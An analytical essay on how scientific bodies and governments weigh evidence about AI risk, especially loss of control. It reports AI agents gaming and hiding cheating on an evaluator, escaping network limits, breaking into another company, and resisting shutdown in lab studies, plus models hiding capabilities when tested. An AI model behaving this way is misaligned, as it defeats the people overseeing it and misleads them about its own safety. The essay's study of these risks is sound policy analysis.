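The last problem, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, has no parallel in the earlier cases. Measuring the ozone layer, for example, did not change how it behaved. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more testing of the same kind will make it look safer but will not improve its behaviour outside tests.

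The 2025 report described two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. Some rules commit a company or government to a particular precaution if a particular warning sign appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. The first kind resembles the plan that American officials could have made in 1976, to store the flu vaccine and use it only after a second outbreak. Such rules work only if the sign appears before the harm does and somebody is looking for it.

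António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was free to prescribe policy. Launching the panel's report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). His message was much simpler than the report's, which lists seven areas where the panel could not draw confident conclusions, from jobs to the risk that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. Guterres had good evidence for harms that the panel had documented, such as sexual images of children made with AI. For dangers where the science is far from settled, the argument for acting now depends on the harm that delay could cause.

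### How the wording on loss of control changed

Both projects discuss the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, which is the most disputed of the dangers they cover.

| Document | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | These are "hypothetical future scenarios". Researchers broadly agree that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. On the next several years, experts' views range from "implausible" to "likely". |
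| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Current systems still lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas. Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | The risk "grows significantly" as people give agents more autonomy. Reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. |
| UN panel's brief, September 2026 | Agents at a leading company have broken out of their limits. Stopping them does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. |

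Some of these changes followed new evidence. Between the first two reports, the software tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. Researchers also published experiments showing that models can often detect when they are being tested. Asked in February 2026 what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). By July, the UN panel could cite laboratory studies in which AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

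Other changes were editorial. The 2026 summary omits the word "hypothetical", although no system had escaped human control in the meantime. It also no longer gives the range of expert opinion on how likely a loss of control is. This makes the summary less informative, because "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely" told readers how deeply the experts were divided. The UN panel cites a 2015 paper to support its statement that methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The statement is probably true, but a paper from 2015 can't show that the methods are still underdeveloped in 2026.

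The definition of loss of control also changed, which makes the documents hard to compare. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path" to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, quotes a fuller definition from the 2026 edition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The UN panel's September brief has a broader definition, which covers any situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies uses similar wording, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

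Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment on a Friday and engineers need until Monday to shut it down, but it does little damage. That would be a temporary loss of control under the UN brief's definition, but not a loss of control at all under the 2026 report's. Someone who read the four documents in order might think the danger had become more imminent, partly because the definition had broadened to include less serious incidents.

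*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, scored existing studies on construct validity (whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the laboratory). The review found that current and near-term models may have some of the properties that could lead to a loss of control, but that the evidence makes such scenarios only weakly plausible. It attributed this to the immaturity of the tests and warned against concluding that the risk is low. The review gives good grounds for doubting anyone who is confident about this danger in either direction.

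### What eighteen months does to a finding

The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR, which produces the measure, expresses the length of a task as the time a human expert would need for it. If a committee takes 18 months to study AI, the tasks lengthen in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(18/7) ≈ 6 at the slower rate, or 2^(18/4) ≈ 23 at the faster one

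If the committee began when agents could handle half-hour tasks, it would publish when they could handle tasks of about 3 to 11 hours. Its draft might describe an assistant that needs checking several times a morning, when readers were already using one that worked alone all day. The pace also appears to have picked up. In the panel's own graph, task length doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. At the recent pace, it would grow about 15-fold in 18 months.

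The calculation covers only certain software tasks, and the trend could slow down. An agent that can do tasks 15 times as long is not 15 times as dangerous. Some findings also go out of date slowly. An explanation of why companies withhold test results would probably still be accurate after 18 months, while a statement that AI "cannot yet" do something might be wrong by the time it is published.

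Even a few weeks' delay before publication can matter. Work on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio said he had until recently thought such a breakthrough out of reach. He added a note at the front explaining this and advising people to read the risk assessments with the advance in mind. The note took little time to write and left the agreed text unchanged. National Academies committees could add similar notes, since changing the agreed text is usually what takes so long.

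The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its evidence was recent, and some figures were from that April. Most of the delay came before the writing began. The report came out 21 months after the experts called for a panel, long enough for the tasks AI can complete to become 8 to 38 times longer. Governments could avoid much of that delay next time by having a panel in place before they need one, and they now have one for AI.

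The panel's haste led to some errors. It writes in the summary that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945, but in a later chapter that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. It also describes a "1,000% surge" in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, but the rise from between 20 and 30 to 423 is an increase of at least 1,300%. Neither error affects a conclusion, and a few errors of this size seem acceptable in exchange for a report that is more than a year more up to date.

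### A brief in two months

The General Assembly also lets the panel publish short "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. The panel released the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the breach to July.

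The agents had also bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. No human directed the individual steps. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research.

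The panel drew two lessons. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried by the second, that the way companies now train AI can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. More capable agents might be better at this, so safeguards that work today could fail later. The panel also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems.

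The brief combines alarm about present safeguards with stated uncertainty about a catastrophe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but also does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. The World Health Organization needed a similar message in March 2020. However, journalists could easily report only half of such a message. Xinhua's story reported that safeguards were "unraveling" but left out the panel's statement that it was not predicting a severe loss of control.

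The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of such an event, and wrote that no reliable estimate was available. That is true, but governments could still use unreliable estimates. The 2022 forecasting tournament, for instance, produced two estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI, one from AI experts and a much lower one from superforecasters. The panel could have published both with a warning that little evidence supports them, or polled its own 40 members anonymously. Even the lower estimate would be high enough to justify some precautions, so ministers would have learned something from the range.

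The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post revisions at the same address, with earlier versions listed. This lets the panel publish quickly without having to defend every sentence for years. Hurried National Academies reports don't have this protection.

### Too alarmed, or too mild?

The brief drew criticism within weeks. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief treats a company's failure as unexplained machine behavior. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce the rules weakly.

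Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel cautioned that words such as "cheat" and "try" were only shorthand. But it then compared some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans, and wrote that agents "willingly" gave up a reward to benefit their group. Tucker and colleagues say that the agents' text reflects what is plausible given a model's training data and instructions, and is not evidence of intentions. They also think the panel did not need to invoke catastrophe, because a company's liability for the damage it causes is reason enough to act.

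The brief is right that the panel's language sometimes goes further than its disclaimer allows, and that talk of rogue agents can distract from the people who deployed them. But its account of what went wrong is closer to the panel's than it suggests. It describes a system that takes harmful shortcuts whenever a goal is fixed and the rules are weak, and the panel is worried about that kind of system, whatever one calls its motives. The two disagree mainly about who should answer for it, and governments can hold a company responsible while also studying how its agents behave. As the brief mentions, liability also has a limit, because a court can make a company pay for a break-in but can't recover losses larger than the company is worth.

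Critics could argue that the assessments are too mild largely by citing the assessments themselves. In his note about o3, Bengio admitted that progress had surprised him and many other experts. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents had gotten into another company's computers.

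The break-in did not prove that statement wrong, because OpenAI stopped the activity and the report's definition required control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain. But a reader in February could reasonably have taken "lack the capabilities" to mean that nothing like the July incident was about to happen. The report would have prepared that reader better by describing the smaller failures that were likely to come first.

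So far, the assessments seem to have understated how fast AI was improving. Nobody can yet check whether they overstate or understate the risk of a catastrophe.

### What the National Academies have and haven't covered

On 24 September 2026, three days after the UN brief, the US National Academies published a summary of their own recent work on AI. Kearney lists four main items:

- a 2024 expert group on using AI responsibly in research
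- a 2025 consensus study on AI and the future of work
- a 2025 consensus study on AI in the life sciences, including its possible misuse in biology
- a 2026 rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity

The academies published the consultation well before they could have finished a full study begun at the same time. In the headline of their announcement, they said that AI will raise cybersecurity risks in the near term but could strengthen security in the long run with investment and coordination. Cybersecurity suits the rapid format because researchers can measure much of what matters. For example, the UN panel reports that the best success rate on one test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

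None of the four items the academies highlighted is about losing control of AI systems, although the list came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when, in Kearney's words, worries about the newest models were "dominating headlines". The academies may have addressed the subject elsewhere. Kearney's list is a selection, the academies' magazine has published dozens of essays on AI, and a study of cybersecurity or biology may discuss autonomous systems.

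One possible explanation is that their remit leads them to avoid subjects where they think the evidence is insufficient. The October review's verdict of weak plausibility suggests that they might well have judged the evidence on loss of control insufficient. But a committee could have studied the July incident itself, which left records and had already led to an independent investigation.

A second possible explanation is a lack of money, although the academies used their own funds for the 2025 climate review. A third is that the review had already angered some members of Congress, and the academies may have sensibly wanted to avoid another political fight so soon. All three explanations are guesses, and the academies' list doesn't show which of them mattered, if any did.

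The academies' presidents could have filled the gap with a statement in their own names, as they did over measles. They could have explained in a page that experts disagree widely about loss of control, that the July incident deserved study and that the academies had not yet assessed it. This would have committed them to very little. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Kearney that the academies were "continually seeking opportunities" to explore how people can pursue AI safely.

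### A "failure of imagination"

The US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence warned, in a report that became public around 1 September 2026, that a failure of imagination about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster on the scale of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The phrase "failure of imagination" comes from the official inquiry into those attacks. *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that the government had failed to take seriously "a threat that did not fit existing categories", and that AI presented a similar challenge.

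The dangers the committee described fit existing categories fairly well. It wrote about adversaries using AI to run cyber operations, produce propaganda and gather information faster and more cheaply than before. These threats are real, but intelligence agencies have tracked them for decades. The July incident, in which the agents acted without a human directing each step, is a better example of something officials might fail to imagine.

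Buchanan concluded that the United States should keep its lead in AI and do everything it could to deny the technology to China. Szilard and Einstein likewise warned of a weapon in 1939 to get work on it started. A committee of politicians can issue such a warning without waiting for reviewers, but it will tend to choose dangers that involve an enemy. The episode also weakens the political explanation for the academies' choice of subjects, because it shows that Congress would listen to at least some warnings about AI.

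### What governments did next

According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control over AI among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce.

Both measures came after the first International AI Safety Report, but the report didn't necessarily cause them. California's law followed a state-commissioned report that mentioned loss of control. Rishi Bommasani helped write both reports, so he may have carried ideas between them. The laws are modest and mainly require companies to look for a problem and report it. This suits a danger that nobody can yet measure, because the rules cost fairly little and produce some of the missing evidence.

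Other governments have concentrated on research and talks. Singapore brought scientists together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on what safety researchers should study first. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates those priorities to account for autonomous agents and growing misuse. Many other measures remain voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but they set most of the thresholds for action themselves.

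Delegates to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had five days to read the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page. If the trend the panel cites continues until then, AI agents will be able to complete software tasks about three to six times as long as those they could manage when the first report came out.

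## How much evidence should come before a warning or a rule?

Researchers disagree about how governments should handle the evidence dilemma. Some want scientific bodies and governments to keep their standards of evidence high, even if this makes them slow. Others reply that a high standard can prevent the evidence from ever being produced. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a warning, a reporting duty and a ban need different amounts of evidence.

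### Science as a court

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analysed OpenAI's training figures, defended slow standards in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra compares science to a court. A judge may keep rumours about the defendant's whereabouts from the jury, although a sensible person trying to work out what happened would give them some weight. Scientific norms also exclude a lot of reasonable evidence, so science often reaches the truth later than some individuals do. For example, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a rough consensus.

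Some arithmetic shows what this exclusion can cost. Suppose a danger starts out 1% likely and ten weak clues appear, each twice as likely to turn up if the danger is real. No single clue would persuade a journal's reviewers. But if the clues are independent, each one doubles the odds, which become:

(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3, or a probability of about 91%

If all ten clues repeat one original rumour, they double the odds only once, and the probability rises to about 2%. Jurors often can't tell which of these situations they are in, which is a good reason to keep rumours from them.

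Cotra's own reason is that everybody has biases and conflicts of interest. A scientist's honesty is hard to check, but colleagues can check whether the scientist registered a study plan in advance and whether the result replicates. If governments relaxed these norms, Cotra would expect "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" sooner than careful AI rules. This is a strong argument, because an official who is allowed to act on a plausible hunch about AI could also act on a plausible-sounding hunch about vaccines.

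Yet Cotra also thinks that for AI these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the field changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, some participants dropped out and others changed what they worked on, because they did not want to do their normal work without AI. Randomised trials are the kind of evidence that cautious scientists trust most, and within a year this one had become hard to repeat. Forecasts also became outdated quickly. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged predictions about AI's software skills "much too conservative" a month after making them.

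Cotra does not conclude that scientists should lower their standards. AI agents now give researchers plenty of behaviour to study, and Cotra hopes a consensus strong enough to support technical standards can form in time. More evidence would help, but it would not shorten the delays caused by infrequent review committee meetings.

Another answer, suggested by the court comparison, is that different steps should require different amounts of evidence. A judge can authorise a search on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict, because a search does less harm to an innocent person and may turn up the evidence that settles the case. By the same reasoning, a national academy could publish its uncertainty about a product, or a government could demand the maker's test results, long before anyone could justify a ban. Rudner's argument about inductive risk supports the same conclusion, since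 it holds that the evidence a decision needs depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Strong evidence before costly rules

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would, among other things, have made AI developers disclose more about their safety practices. Newsom and several members of Congress objected that it dealt with future harms that nobody had observed. That year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers also called for AI policy to follow the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the group's main condition, that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

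This condition covers only measures that are costly or hard to undo. In 2025 the group, by then twenty people, wrote that governments could in the meantime encourage companies to test models before release, make them disclose their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from lawsuits.

The group also wanted officials to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This test is useful for a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, because the recipe may already be in a library. It is less useful for loss of control, because a search engine cannot escape from its operators. All of that risk is therefore marginal, and the comparison doesn't help anyone estimate it.

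Arvind Narayanan, a member of the group, and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, took a harder line on extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If its reason is a probability, it has to explain where the number came from. They think a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI:

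1. The forecaster can count similar past events. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might differ by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers they count. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
2. The forecaster can calculate from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
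3. The forecaster can rely on judgement and point to a good record. But a good record on elections says little about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only about one time in a hundred, and then by very little. Telling reliably which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

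They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

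Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that nobody can verify these estimates of AI risk, but less convincingly that governments should ignore them. A government that does nothing is guessing too, because it assumes the danger is too unlikely to justify acting. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

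A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that giving probabilities makes forecasters accountable because it shows who predicts AI progress well. This is true for AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor agree are worth forecasting, but not for extinction, because nobody will ever have a track record of predicting it.

Poor estimates can still be good enough for some decisions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. If a reporting duty were justified above a 0.1% chance, and a halt to AI development only above 5%, everyone in that middle half would support the reporting duty, but they would split over the halt. Most superforecasters would probably support reporting too, since their median was 0.38%, though at least a quarter of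 them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar policy for different reasons. They want governments to choose measures that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues object that a government waiting for evidence assumes somebody will collect and publish it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

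Good results can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still be about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of nine successes in a row.

Casper and colleagues then compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies stressed scientific doubt to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess whether some quotations came from the AI debate or from opponents of tobacco and climate policy, which is surprisingly hard to do. They also quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay. He later called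 a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green's "always" goes too far. In the summer of 1976, an official who asked for a second outbreak of swine flu before vaccinating the whole country would have been right. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because cigarette makers hid the danger, while the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Still, companies have misused demands for evidence, so it matters who is making the demand and whether they hold the missing data.

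A more useful part of the paper distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because that is how a government would find out more. They propose fifteen such measures:

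| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Build expertise | A government institute that studies and tests AI |
| Know which systems exist | A register of advanced models; basic facts about each; records of the computing power behind them |
| Look for dangers | The company's own risk assessment; an independent one; a plan to reduce the risks |
| Prepare for trouble | Records of security measures and of shutdown procedures |
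| Learn from use | Regular monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-made content |
| Make the records matter | Publication with sensitive details removed; power for courts to compare companies' records; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and Britain and the United States one each.

Some object that the rules would burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding steps. Others fear that reporting would lead to stricter rules later. The researchers reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

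Compulsory reports have another weakness. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns engineers not to put a suspected fault in an email, because a lawyer might one day read it out in court. They see this advice as a reason to make documentation compulsory. But a company's lawyers can still make a required risk assessment vague, and the proposed comparison in court would come only after somebody had sued.

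The two camps mostly agree on policy. Both want testing before release, public disclosure, monitoring afterwards and easier access for independent researchers, and would let a government postpone its most drastic measures. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and another member of the group for discussions, though they criticised the group's 2024 article for setting vague goals and for not disclosing that five of its contributors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. In 2025 the group made much more specific proposals and listed many of its members' company ties.

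The two groups still differ on whom the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues would decide by a model's cost or the computing power used to build it, reasoning that the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group thinks these are poor measures of danger and warns against relying on them alone. Casper and colleagues seem right about a simple register, but if the rules required an expensive audit, a poor measure would waste far more of a small company's money.

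Reporting duties also take time to lead to further action. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that governments should start with transparency laws and use what they learn to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time to pass one law, study the results and pass another. If Amodei is right about the timing, governments would need to decide how to respond to worrying findings before receiving them.

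### California's historical cases

After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on governing AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which neither supports nor opposes any particular bill. The report argues that evidence should not be limited to observed harm and can include predictions from simulations, tests designed to make a system fail, and comparisons with the past. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

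Their first case is the early internet. Researchers had described its weak security by the 1970s, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they became much harder to fix as businesses built on them.

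The other two main cases concern companies that knew more than they said. Tobacco firms privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for research that made the harm seem uncertain. Oil companies modelled global warming well, but the American Petroleum Institute played it down in a 1980 booklet. Six months earlier, its own task force had heard that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should make companies disclose what they know and have independent experts check it. They add that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil firms.

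They also give seat belts as an example of regulation that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful.

These cases support the recommendation on disclosure well, since secrecy caused much of the harm in two of them. They are a poor guide to how often early action is worthwhile, because the danger was real every time, and anyone who studies only real dangers will find that earlier action would have been better. If the report had included the swine flu programme of 1976, it would have needed to explain how a government can tell a real danger from a false alarm at the time.

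### Smoke in the room

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued instead that experts would be slow to warn mainly because they feared looking foolish, and that stronger evidence might not overcome that fear. His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, released smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, people on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, and most had done something about it within four minutes. *Bystander Apathy* gives the results for three versions of the experiment:

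| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment* describes the 38% as a share of individuals, but it is the share of groups in which anybody spoke up, three groups out of eight. This makes the result more striking. If each member of a group had been as likely to act as a person alone, the chance that at least one of the three would report the smoke was:

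1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

For that figure to fall to 38%, each person's chance of acting would have to drop from 75% to about 15%. With only eight groups, the true figure could be well above or below 38%, but it is very unlikely to be near 98%.

Psychologists have two main explanations. People may try to look calm while they check how others react, and then take one another's calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong. They may also feel less responsible when somebody else could act. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports a separate experiment that supports the second explanation. Participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure, and those who believed others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to report it. They couldn't see the other listeners, so calm faces can't have been the reason.

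Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task, would have no such alarm because every sign of its approach would be open to argument. When a computer beat a champion at the board game Go, for instance, a sceptic could say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

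He also doubted that confident experts had worked out their forecasts. At one conference, he asked panelists who thought general AI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. They fell silent, and then two gave tentative answers. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers forecast that machines would outperform people at every task in 45 years, but their forecast was more than 120 years when the question was about occupations. Question order may explain part of that gap, but firm forecasts should not differ that much.

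### Do committees behave like bystanders?

The students were in an unfamiliar room and had a few minutes to react. Members of an expert committee have months, discuss the danger openly, and have been appointed to give an opinion. These differences should make silence less likely, so the 38% can't be used to estimate how often a committee will fail to warn.

Some of the same behaviour appears among experts. Climate scientists in 1989 were reluctant to say in public what James Hansen was telling Congress, and one of President Ford's swine flu advisers later regretted keeping quiet. In the swine flu case, silence contributed to an alarm that proved too large. People seem to hide whichever view looks out of place, which could lead committees to overstate a danger as well as to warn too late. An anonymous poll before the discussion would guard against both mistakes.

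A weaker sense of responsibility may matter more between organisations than within them. A national academy can assume a United Nations panel is dealing with loss of control, while the panel expects governments to act and governments wait for the academy. Nobody has tested this experimentally, but such waiting would keep all three silent even if every expert involved were brave.

Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. AI has passed many milestones that people once thought distant, but experts still disagree about what those milestones mean, even after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

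He expected embarrassment to keep researchers from calling general AI near until just before it arrived, and he seems to have been wrong. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement about extinction, and by 2026 the heads of large companies were talking about powerful AI within a year or two. His argument becomes hard to test if a defender replies that general AI must therefore be very close, because it would then fit any outcome.

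People can now say they are worried, but that has not been enough to slow development. In 2026 employees of several AI companies, together with the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement that society "may need the option to buy time". According to the text reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they added that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The students in the smoky room would have lost only a little dignity by leaving, but a company that stops first could lose its market, so it needs some assurance that its rivals will stop too.

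### Agreeing on the alarm in advance

A rule with an agreed trigger is meant to provide a warning signal where none exists. The people involved decide beforehand which result will count as a warning and what they will do if they see it. They can agree to the rule even if they disagree about how likely that result is, because those who think it will never come give up little by agreeing.

For example, in early 2025 Anthropic's safety policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In late February the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it applied the protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as evidence that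 the risks were growing, but it also shows that a company can act quickly when it has already chosen its response.

Suppose that without a policy, Anthropic would have needed six months to agree on what the test results meant and another six to choose the protections. The trigger would then have saved a year. If the amount of harm that can be prevented falls steadily to zero over two years, a one-year delay loses half of it. Anthropic also acted without waiting for proof of danger. For this one risk, it followed something like Szilard's rule from 1939, which was practical because the precaution was limited and the model still went on sale.

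A rule triggered by a test result is only as reliable as the test. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches four out of five dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. If dangerous models often recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test might catch only one in five. A pass would then lower the chance only to about 26%, but it would have the same effect under the rule. This is a practical worry because some models already recognise tests.

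A poor test can also trigger a warning or a rule without good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question that uses graduate exam scores to judge when machines will match human intelligence. They accepted the forecasters' 96% probability that this would happen before 2040, but thought the definition was too diluted for the answer to mean much for policy. A law with the same trigger could impose heavy burdens because a model had become good at exams. Google used a more careful design, with an early warning set below the level it considered critical. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the early warning level for cyberattacks, which gave the company some time to prepare and to check the test.

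A company bound by a trigger may also be able to rewrite it. Anthropic wrote its own policy and can change it, and the policy had reached version 3.0 by early 2026, according to the newsletter issue *AI 157 Burn the Boats*. A new version is not necessarily weaker, and Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to revise thresholds, and even replace the measure behind them, because a fixed number soon goes out of date. But a company might raise a threshold just as its next model is about to cross it. A regulator could prevent this by applying any change only to models that have not yet begun testing, and by requiring the company to publish its reasons. A company that sets its own rules can promise to do the same, but its rivals have no strong reason to believe it.

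Governments can also act early and set a date for the measure to expire. This limits the harm from a false alarm and requires supporters to make their case again when they know more. American pesticide regulators do something similar when they grant conditional approvals and later re-examine products already on sale. The containment rules for recombinant DNA had no expiry date, and they stayed stricter than necessary for perhaps two years while officials held hearings on relaxing them.

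Expiry dates work less well for rules about harms that appear slowly. If a harm takes ten years to show up, a rule that lapses after two will probably expire while the figures still look reassuring, and companies that expect it to lapse may wait for that to happen. A legislature can reduce this problem by pairing the rule with a duty to report, so that it has new evidence when it decides whether to renew the rule.
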